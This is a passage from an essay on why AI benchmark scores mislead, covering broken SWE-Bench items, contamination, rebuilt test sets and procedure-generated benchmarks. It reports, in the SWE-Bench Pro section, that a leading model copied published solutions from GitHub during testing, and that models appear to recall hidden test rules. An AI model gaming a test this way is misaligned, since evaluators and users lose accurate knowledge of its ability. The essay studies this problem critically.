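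OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit, so outsiders cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra (2026) makes this complaint in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and adds that developers already knew about the leakage. In April 2026, OpenAI had reported GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro despite attaching a note about memorisation to it.

### Can a model score 80 per cent if 30 per cent of the items are broken?

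A score of 80.3 per cent does not by itself prove that models had seen or copied answers, because 70 per cent is the highest possible fair score only if nobody can pass a broken item fairly. OpenAI also counted items as broken if their tests checked too little, and a model can pass those with incomplete work. These items made up 4.1 per cent of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4 per cent by the engineers'.

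Models can sometimes pass items with overly strict tests too, if they happen to choose the name or wording that the test requires. If models pass such items as often as the best submissions passed the flagged items in SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling rises again. All figures are percentages of the benchmark.

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken items | 27.4 | 34.1 |
| Highest score if no broken item can pass | 72.6 | 65.9 |
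| Highest score if items with lenient tests pass | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| Highest score if 31 per cent of the other broken items also pass | 83.9 | 83.0 |

Lenient tests alone leave the score four or five points short of 80.3, and lucky matches could make up the difference, so the score alone can't prove leakage. The calculation doesn't rule leakage out either, because some of the passes behind the 31 per cent may have come from memory.

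Models could also cheat without training on the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The difference of 114 tasks is nearly 16 per cent of the benchmark. Because the model looked up the answers during the test, this is a fault in the software running the test rather than contamination, and evaluators can fix it by cutting off network access.

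### Repairs and replacements

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, wrote the benchmark makers' response to such criticism. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the 731 tasks, and they repaired 391 and discarded 89. For 223 of these 480 tasks, the only specific changes were to files used in marking, so the total does not mean that two thirds of the benchmark's tasks had been impossible.

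The engineers repaired descriptions and almost never changed the hidden tests. A repair counted only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, worked from the new description and passed the tests. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample", but the original description gave no reason to remove the ending from "Sample.app". After this rule was added to the description, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

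On the repaired benchmark, the best of the eleven systems tested scored 99.4 per cent and the weakest 87.2. The benchmark was therefore already saturated at the top when it was released, though scores on a harder subset of 51 tasks still ranged from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. Dan and colleagues argue that the full set remains useful for comparing weaker systems and for checking that a product still works. They acknowledge that their precautions stop models from looking up answers but not from recalling memorised ones. By the leakage formula, a score of 99.4 per cent could come from a model with p = 0.994 that has memorised none of the items, or from one with p = 0.94 that has memorised 90 per cent of them.

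OpenAI named no successor in July, according to The Decoder, but the testing company Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June. The switch raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and moved it past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects. The task writers never submitted their solutions to those projects, which limits contamination, and their tests check what a program does rather than how it works. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists two other contenders: ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild whole programs, and ITBench-AA, in which they diagnose failures in computer systems.

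DeepSWE has some of the old faults. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of its 113 task descriptions as incomplete. *DeepSWE v1.1*, a June 2026 revision notice, mentions repairs for "dependency drift", meaning changes to other software that a task relies on.

Models also show signs of having adapted to DeepSWE. A variant called MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of its tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 per cent on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. These drops could be due to training on the original tasks, practice on similar ones, or the altered tasks being harder.

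Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, provides more direct evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a harmony exercise, it gave the exact ranges that the tests allowed for all four voices. A model might guess some of these rules from ordinary musical knowledge, so stating them is weaker evidence than reciting a complete test item.

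### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Even a benchmark with sound, unseen items and stable software may measure something other than the ability in its title. *Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports claims about that ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, assessed it for 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and automated screening, and had 29 experts review the rest.

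The reviewers separated the phenomenon a benchmark is supposed to measure from the task and the scoring rule. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined their phenomenon, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the phenomenon, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

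The choice of items can also undermine validity. About 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied partly on material chosen because it was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics examination that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

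Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of the most widely quoted. Still, poor validity is a more basic problem than the other four faults. It need not change over time, so it isn't drift, and new items of the same kind would not fix it. Electrical metrologists have a theory that links a Josephson voltage to the volt, but many benchmark makers have no agreed definition of what they are measuring.

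### The operationalist reply

Percy Bridgman's proposal to define each quantity by the operation that measures it suggests a way to avoid these problems. If "SWE-bench ability" means whatever a run of SWE-bench Verified measures, the score can't be wrong. A model that has memorised half the answers has exactly the ability its score indicates, just as the prototype kilogram always had a mass of one kilogram by definition.

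This is consistent, but it isn't how people use benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks, unlike rulers, measure abstract concepts indirectly, so researchers need to define the concept before checking the test against it. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team around the model, wanting to know how it will handle next month's bugs. If the model got that score largely from memory, then, like a length measured against the dictator's beard, the score may be correct by definition and still be a bad predictor.

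Strict operationalism also produces too many abilities, because any change to the test procedure defines a new one. Running 477 items instead of 500 would measure a different ability, and so would using a new scaffold. Two developers rarely run a test in exactly the same way, so an evaluator who followed Bridgman could hardly ever conclude that one model was better than another.

An operationalist could answer that the operation includes the condition that the model has not seen the items before. A contaminated run would then fail to measure the ability, much as a hardness test fails if the technician applies the wrong load. This seems right, but it does not make leakage easier to detect. The technician can check the load, but an evaluator often can't see the training data and can't tell from the score whether the model met the condition.

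### Coils do not study

The national laboratories' coils and cells drifted by themselves, and reading a laboratory's records could not bring a visitor's coil closer to one ohm. Some benchmark faults also arise by themselves, for example when a test expects a particular year or depends on software that changes. Evaluators can catch these faults with an independent check, as metrologists did. Dan and colleagues, for example, confirmed that the reference solution passed and an empty answer failed on all 642 of their tasks.

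When a benchmark is contaminated, the model being measured changes and the standard stays the same. A model that finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out should get the same score on it today as in 2024, if the software is the same. A drifting coil, however, gives a wrong value for everything measured against it. Metrologists could therefore correct a drifting unit for everyone at once, whereas a contaminated benchmark needs a separate correction for each model. Across the four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the leaked share of HumanEval ranged from 6.7 to 96.3 per cent.

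AI developers also have an incentive to raise benchmark scores, because they use high scores to promote their models, whereas nobody profited when a coil drifted. Even developers who keep test items out of their training data tend to adopt whatever techniques raise the score. Bean and colleagues warn that choosing techniques this way can fit models to a benchmark over time, in effect contaminating it.

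Comparing the coils in a group could not reveal a drift that they all shared. Similarly, a larger benchmark drawn from the same public sources may leak as badly as a small one. A useful check has to come from a source that the same leak could not have reached.

Faulty benchmark items have a closer electrical parallel in the silver recipe of 1893, which left out conditions that affected the deposit. Similarly, a hidden test may require a function name that the task never states. In both cases, competent people can follow the written instructions and get different results. But the silver recipe was already a written procedure that named no particular object, so this precedent gives no reason to expect that procedures would cure the fault.

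Premise 3 holds for software that ages and partly for faulty items, but not for contamination, the fault that makes people want to do without fixed items. Publishing the charge of the electron does not change it, but a benchmark's answers are useful as a standard only while models have not learned them.

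## Benchmarks specified by a procedure

If a benchmark's answers lose their value once models have learned them, evaluators could publish rules for making questions instead of a list of questions, and discard each question after one use. Premise 5 of the argument from precedent implies that such rules would resist drift and contamination. Researchers have rebuilt several benchmarks by hand from their original instructions, and programs now produce new questions on demand, so there is evidence on how well this works.

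### The score as an average over possible items

The items in any one test of a procedure-specified benchmark are a sample of those its rules could produce. Suppose that the rules produce item x with probability P(x), and that a model passes this item with probability s(x). The model's score is its expected mark,

p = Σ P(x) s(x)

where the sum covers every possible item. For example, if the rules are equally likely to produce any of a million items, and a model always passes 700,000 of them and always fails the rest, then p = 0.7.

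Running a model on every possible item is rarely practical. An evaluator instead draws n items at random and uses the share that the model passes as an estimate of p. This estimate varies from sample to sample. If the draws are independent, its standard error, the typical size of the variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model would answer 70 per cent of all possible items correctly, its score on a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of √(0.21 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. About 19 samples in 20 will give a score between 67 and 73 per cent. If two laboratories each draw their own 1,000 items, their scores will typically differ by about 2 points, even if neither makes a mistake. When they only want to compare two models, they can reduce this problem by giving both the same new items.

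Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. An evaluator would need about 43 million items to bring the standard error of a score of 0.7 down to 100 ppm of its value, the limit within which national laboratories kept the international units.

The formula covers only the random variation from sampling items. If two laboratories interpret the rules differently, they sample from different populations, and their scores will approach different values of p as the number of items grows.

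### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test whether a program can recognise what is in a picture. By 2019 they had been comparing models on the same test images for almost ten years, and many suspected that the models had become adapted to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original instructions again, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

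The researchers took photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet had, and from a similar period. Paid workers saw a grid of 48 photographs with the name of a class, such as "goldfish", and picked out those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers also put original ImageNet photographs in the grids to measure their selection frequencies. For each class, they then chose ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, which gave 10,000 in all.

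Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models in per cent.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

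With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop. Adaptation to the old photographs is also unlikely to explain it. The newest models had the most opportunity to adapt, so if adaptation were the cause, they should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the others. The new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. The team also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test with smaller pictures, and again found large drops and almost the same ranking.

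That left a difference between the two populations of photographs. To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, Recht and colleagues used different selection rules to make two more test sets from the same candidates.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
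| Take any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr that, on average, more than 70 per cent of workers had selected. A procedure that specified only these properties would allow scores to differ by 14 points. Nearly all the neural networks in the study that came after AlexNet scored within about 14 points of one another.

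### A biased step in the recipe

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. The paper explains the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps the few that land heads each time. Their records now match those of the trick coins, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

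Ten workers' opinions of a photograph are a noisy measurement in the same way. Most of the Flickr candidates were less clear than the photographs in ImageNet, which its makers had already filtered. A candidate with a high selection frequency from ten workers was therefore more likely to have got it by luck than an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues use, matching with n workers gives a share n/(n + a + b) of the new photographs the intended distribution of clarity, and the rest resemble the unfiltered candidates. Here a and b describe how clarity varies among the candidates. With a = b = 2 and ten workers, the share is 10/14, or 71 per cent. More workers would raise it, but it never reaches 100 per cent.

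To test the explanation, the team had 40 new workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original ImageNet photographs and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, so the new test was harder. Correcting for this difference reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

Recht and colleagues had documented their work carefully, but anyone who copied it exactly would have made the same error. The number of workers per photograph affected the result in a way nobody had suspected, as the filter paper had in the silver voltameter.

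The models kept their ranking because the error made the test harder for all of them by similar amounts. This is the best argument for keeping fixed benchmarks. A company choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better, and after almost a decade of use, models still ranked in nearly the same order on ImageNet's original photographs as on new ones. But the ImageNet models were trained on photographs separate from the test, whereas language models train on text from much of the web, which may include the test itself.

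### New questions for an old arithmetic test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rebuild of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. To make the new benchmark, GSM1k, researchers at Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved the problems independently, and the team discarded any where the two answers differed. It then removed some problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

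The team also checked that the two tests were equally hard. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models whose training data was older than GSM8K, and so could not have included it, scored about the same on both tests.

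Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores fell at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families but hardly changed for the leading models of the time. For a model that passes 70 per cent of items, the standard error of the difference between its scores on two tests of these lengths is about 1.8 points. Chance could therefore explain a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model, but is very unlikely to explain a drop of 8. Models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of them.

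The drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k varied greatly from model to model, unlike the drops on ImageNet. Two models a few points apart on GSM8K could therefore rank in the opposite order on GSM1k. A ranking is most likely to stay the same when a benchmark is rebuilt if all the models had the same exposure to the old items, which is hard to establish for language models.

More recent rebuilds have used language models to write the questions. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that writes questions from source documents. Its developers used it to remake seven subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and ran eight models on both versions. The models ranked in the same order by average score on both. Across the 56 model-subject pairs, however, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38, perhaps partly because some subjects had become easier or harder.

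The choice of model to write the questions also matters. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.923 between rankings on generated tests and rankings on tests written by people when Llama-4-Maverick wrote the generated questions. When gpt-4.1-mini wrote them, the correlation was 0.742, and the test made models look better than they were. A procedure that uses a language model to write questions therefore has to name the model, and the company that runs it may later withdraw it.

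### From one question to thousands

A program can make new items more consistently than a group of people can. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns GSM8K questions into templates. The same method could make a template from an invented question such as "Maya shares 24 apples equally among 4 friends. How many does each friend get?"

1. The writer replaces the details that can vary, so that the question becomes "[name] shares n apples equally among k friends".
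2. The writer gives each variable a range and adds any conditions needed for a sensible question. Here k might run from 2 to 9 and n up to 99, and k must divide n exactly.
3. The writer adds a rule for the answer, n / k.
4. A program checks that the template contains none of the original values, that those values meet the conditions, and that the rule gives the original answer, 6.
5. The program draws new values, fills in the question and calculates the answer. A person reads ten of the results.

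This template allows 178 pairs of numbers. With 20 names, it can produce 3,560 different items, all of which are the same division problem.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 templates and drew 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on these tests were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile. But a model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly has a standard error of 4 points on a 100-question test. Its best and worst scores on 50 independent tests should be about 18 points apart, so the spread alone is not evidence of fragility.

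The comparison with the original questions is more informative. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the centre of that model's 50 new scores. Contamination would explain this, but because all the models answered the same 100 questions, it would also be explained if the numbers in the original questions happened to be slightly easier.

Fifty versions of one question also give an evaluator less information than fifty unrelated questions. Treating all 5,000 items as independent gives a standard error of 0.65 points for a model with p = 0.7. If the model passes either all versions of a question or none, the test contains only 100 independent results, and its standard error as a measure of school mathematics in general is 4.6 points. Running a model several times on one item causes a similar problem. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of software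 for such calculations, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) showed that allowing for these repeats can more than triple the standard error.

### New versions of competition problems

Writing templates by hand is slow, so *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) automates it. The paper argues that a benchmark should be a set of programs instead of a list of questions. A language model turns each existing problem into a template, a generator that draws valid values, and a program that calculates the answer. The programs must reproduce the original answer before they are used. Converting all 1,319 GSM8K test questions cost about $100, and AIME problems cost about $11 each. Experts accepted all 220 competition-level items they checked.

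The team ran 16 models on four benchmarks. Beyond-AIME is a much less widely used set of problems that are at least as hard as AIME's. The table gives average scores in per cent. In the last column, 1 would mean that the models' ranking did not change.

| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Change, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 | 0.71 |
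| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 | 0.81 |

All 16 models' scores dropped on both AIME papers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original problems, especially the older ones. The result for GSM8K fits this explanation, even though its questions are widely available online, because leakage can add at most 5 points to the score of a model that would answer 95 per cent of the items correctly without it.

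The evidence is weaker than it looks because each AIME paper has only 30 problems. The team gives a 95 per cent interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points for the 2024 drop, which accounts for differences between models but not between problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so if the new numbers made two problems much harder, every model could lose almost 7 points even if it had never seen the originals. This could happen because AIME's problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. When two other language models wrote the new versions, the drops were similar, at 12.8 and 15.1 points for 2024 and 6.9 and 6.3 for 2025. This rules out a quirk of one writer as the cause, but all three worked from the same 60 problems. As a better test, Cheng and colleagues suggest doing the same with problems published after all the models had finished training. Those should show no drop if familiarity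 is the cause.

The changes in ranking weaken the defence of fixed benchmarks. On AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average loss.

*CoEval* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which a very small model memorised a benchmark. It scored 100 per cent, ahead of the much stronger gpt-4o-mini at 84.5. New items solved the memorisation problem and restored the correct order, with the small model scoring 74 per cent and gpt-4o-mini 81.

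### When the generator becomes training data

The main objection to procedure-specified benchmarks is that a developer can use the procedure to generate and mark practice items, then train a model on them. The training data would not include the test items, but it would include any number of similar ones.

Developers already use programs to generate problems. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, present more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and other subjects, each with a program that marks the answers. They argue that this removes concerns about memorisation because the library never produces the same problem twice. But they built it mainly for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model attempts a problem, a program marks the result, and training makes successful ways of answering more likely. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025),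 in *RLVE*, wrote 400 generators for the same purpose, and *TRON* (2026) adds 520 that produce problems with pictures. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes training models directly on generated problems and their solutions.

The GSM1k results showed signs of the problem. If leaked questions had caused all the drops in score, the models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text should have had the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops was relatively unlikely to reproduce the text. Its developers had used synthetic data about the steps in solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this data passed on GSM8K's methods without its questions.

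### Ten million examples

Suppose a company trains a model on ten million problems from a public generator, along with their answers. An evaluator then tests the model on 1,000 new problems from the same generator, and it scores 99 per cent.

If the generator asks for the product of two random ten-digit numbers, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible questions. The chance that any of the 1,000 test questions appeared in training is about one in eight billion. The model must therefore have learned to multiply ten-digit numbers. It doesn't matter that it learned from the generator, because practice is a legitimate way to learn multiplication.

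The result depends on the number of possible questions. With two-digit numbers there are only 8,100, and the model would have seen each one more than 1,200 times on average, so it could score 99 per cent by memorising the answers.

Suppose the generator is meant to test general reasoning and produces 100 kinds of puzzle. Each kind has so many possible versions that no test item appeared in training, but the model has still seen about 100,000 examples of each kind there. It may have learned 100 separate routines, so its score of 99 per cent is good evidence that it can solve these puzzles but weak evidence that it can reason about an unfamiliar problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison. A model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 of them it may need only something like "muscle memory" for the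 next.

The formula for leaked items describes this case too, with kinds of puzzle in place of items:

S = c + (1 − c)p

Here c is the share of kinds that the model has mastered through practice, and p is its success rate on kinds it has never practised. If the generator is public, a developer can train the model on every kind of puzzle it produces until c is 1. The score is then 100 per cent, whatever p is. Drawing new items does not lower the score, because the model has learned the kinds of puzzle rather than particular items.

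The two cases differ because the multiplication generator can produce every question the ability covers, while the puzzle generator produces only a few examples of what people mean by reasoning. Training on the multiplication questions teaches the whole ability. Training on the puzzles may teach some general reasoning or none, and the score can't show which.

Experiments suggest that training on some problem generators improves a model's performance on others. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 generators as a test and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. Models trained on more generators did better on the 50 they had never seen. Since a single generator can supply unlimited problems, the benefit must have come from the variety of problems rather than their number.

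Stojanovski and colleagues found that the benefit was uneven. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on problems from their mathematics generators. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent. Its score on GSM8K rose by half a point, less than the standard error. Another copy, trained on algorithm problems, improved from 24 to 53 per cent in algebra. Training on algebra slightly lowered the score on a set of visual puzzles.

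### Harder settings, secrets and new families

One possible reply from defenders of generators is to make the problems harder. Most generators have a difficulty setting, such as the number of digits to multiply or the number of nodes in a network. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, fell by 72 points on programming problems and 34 on network problems. They suggest that such models may apply learned templates instead of robust strategies.

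A drop of this kind could have a simpler cause, because longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. Its method may be sound in both cases. Developers can also train models on harder settings. Zeng and colleagues built a system that raises the difficulty, with no upper limit, whenever a model solves at least 90 per cent of the current hardest problems.

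There may also be a limit on how hard generated problems can be. Cheng and colleagues had a language model alter existing problems to make them harder and kept the hardest of up to five attempts. On 14 problems from AIME 2024, the average score fell from 84.9 to 58.6 per cent. On AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, it rose from 31.8 to 40.2 per cent, so the altered problems were easier than the originals. Each answer had to be one that a program could calculate and a language model could distinguish from nearby wrong answers. These requirements probably excluded many of the hardest ideas. Harder settings therefore work better against saturation than against contamination.

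Another reply is to keep part of the procedure secret. It makes sense to hide the random numbers that select the test items, because otherwise anyone with the program can produce the same items in advance. Cheng and colleagues' method calculates these numbers from fixed labels so that others can reproduce every draw. An evaluator could keep the draws reproducible by adding a secret number and publishing it after the test. But this only hides the items until the test, and the model in the puzzle example didn't need them in advance.

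To protect against training on the procedure, the evaluator would have to hide whole kinds of problem. But a reproducible standard was meant to let outsiders build the test themselves. They would instead have to rely on the evaluator, much as laboratories relied on the metal cylinder near Paris for the kilogram. Hidden problems are also hard to keep secret during testing. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k from the public, but to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies that ran them. The researchers assumed that the companies would not train on the questions, but held some problems back in case they did.

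The most promising response is to keep changing the families of problems. A family is everything that one template or generator can produce. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers who train on generated problems disclose which ones they used, and that evaluators reserve entire families for testing. The reserved families have to be related to the training families, but not too closely. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from experience, points out that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an agent may improve by reusing a template. If the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement shows nothing about the agent's ability to learn.

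A test of this kind needs many families. Zeng and colleagues reserved 50 for their test, which contained 2,500 problems. If a model's success rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 50 families has a standard error of about 4 points, even with that many problems. Using four times as many families would halve the standard error.

Writing that many is difficult. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of theirs by hand because the language models they tried in 2025 produced ambiguous questions and unreliable marking programs. Combining existing families takes less work. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) builds larger problems from a pool of 300 families, which can form almost 45,000 different pairs. *Reasoning Core* (2025), an earlier paper on the library of that name, includes planning problems in which the program generates both the task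 and the rules of each imaginary world.

Both of those projects, however, produce problems for training, which shows the weakness of the reply. A rule for making new families is itself a procedure, and once it is public, developers can train on its outputs too. The model may then become good at combinations of 300 known parts, and the evaluator must again ask whether its success shows the intended ability. Generating new families does make it harder to succeed without that ability, since a model that copes with a very wide range of invented rules can probably cope with others. How wide the range must be is unknown.

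### What a program can generate and mark

Automatic marking is easiest when a program can calculate the answer. It is also possible when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in several of Zeng and colleagues' generators.

| Task | How the program makes an item | How it marks an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of numbers | Draws the numbers at random | Sorts them and compares |
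| Complete a Sudoku | Fills a grid correctly, then blanks some cells | Checks the rows, columns and boxes |
| Find the integral of a function | Writes a function and differentiates it | Compares the answer with the original function |
| Find a route that visits every point of a network once | Draws a network | Follows the route |

The Sudoku program never has to solve the puzzle, so it can set problems that are harder than anything it could do itself.

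Cheng and colleagues expect their approach to extend from mathematics to planning, quantitative science and reasoning about code. It doesn't work for questions about concepts or common sense, or for proofs in ordinary language. Zeng and colleagues add creative writing and long research projects to the tasks that no program can mark. Evaluators need people or language models to judge such tasks. In tests of factual knowledge, a program can ask about a known fact in many ways but can't create new facts, so a model could in principle learn every answer. This isn't a problem if the benchmark claims to measure only knowledge of those facts.

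A model's scores on tasks that a program can mark may not indicate how well it does on other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments in which training with an automatic checker soon stopped improving models on open-ended requests, whichever prompts the researchers used. Training with a second model as judge improved both open-ended answers and mathematics. Scores on a benchmark made up entirely of automatically checked problems could therefore rise while the quality of open-ended work stayed the same.

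Automatically generated benchmarks can also contain faulty items. Experts who checked the harder problems from Cheng and colleagues accepted only 75 per cent at first. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, and some questions could be read in two ways although the program produced only one answer. Repairs raised the share to 95 per cent. A mistake in a template affects every item generated from it, so it can do more damage than a bad question in a fixed list, but correcting the template fixes all of those items.

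A program can also leave patterns in its output. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could guess hidden parts of multiple-choice questions. They succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less contamination. They still guessed some correctly, and the researchers suspect this was because the generated questions followed patterns. A model trained on many such questions could learn to exploit those patterns.

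### Contamination and premise 5

Premise 5 is right that a procedure can protect a benchmark from leaked items. The procedure must be able to produce far more items than a model could memorise, and the evaluator must draw the test after training has finished. Many existing generators meet both conditions, and the results for memorised benchmarks show that new items remove the advantage gained by memorising.

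The premise is wrong about training on the procedure unless the procedure covers the whole ability. A published generator is enough to test multiplication of ten-digit numbers, because a model that learns everything the generator can teach has learned what the test is supposed to measure. But a model can master a published generator of general reasoning problems and still fail on other reasoning problems. Evaluators can limit the damage by hiding or replacing families of problems, but the protection then comes from secrecy or constant work rather than the written specification. A specification could protect a test of programming or reasoning by itself only if it covered the whole ability, and premise 4 assumes that somebody can write such a specification.

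## Definitions of ability that name no test items

Premise 4 of the argument from precedent is that a procedure can specify an ability without naming any items. This is true of multiplying ten-digit numbers, because rules for generating the questions cover the whole ability. Nobody has comparable rules for programming or general reasoning. To define those abilities without a list of questions, evaluators would need a fixed reference like the charge of the electron, which is used to define the volt. One candidate replaces the list with every task that a computer could set. Another describes a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can do.

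### Every environment a computer could run

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers, and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned the idea into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

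where μ stands for an environment and the sum covers every environment that a computer program can produce. Agent and environment take turns. The agent acts, then the environment returns something to observe and a numerical reward. A very simple environment might pay out whenever the agent presses the left of two buttons. A chess opponent that rewards the agent for winning is a more complicated one. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total lies between 0 and 1.

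K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight in the spirit of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

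The formula names no test items, so it fits the wording of premise 4. But nobody can calculate it, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program for each environment. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest, a mathematician would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Researchers can set an upper limit on K by finding a short program, but in general they can't prove that it is the shortest.

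This alone doesn't make the definition unusable. The 1948 ampere required infinitely long wires, but laboratories still realized it to a few parts per million because they could calculate from theory how a real coil differs from the ideal. Universal intelligence has a more serious problem, which would remain even if somebody could calculate every K exactly.

### The choice of reference machine

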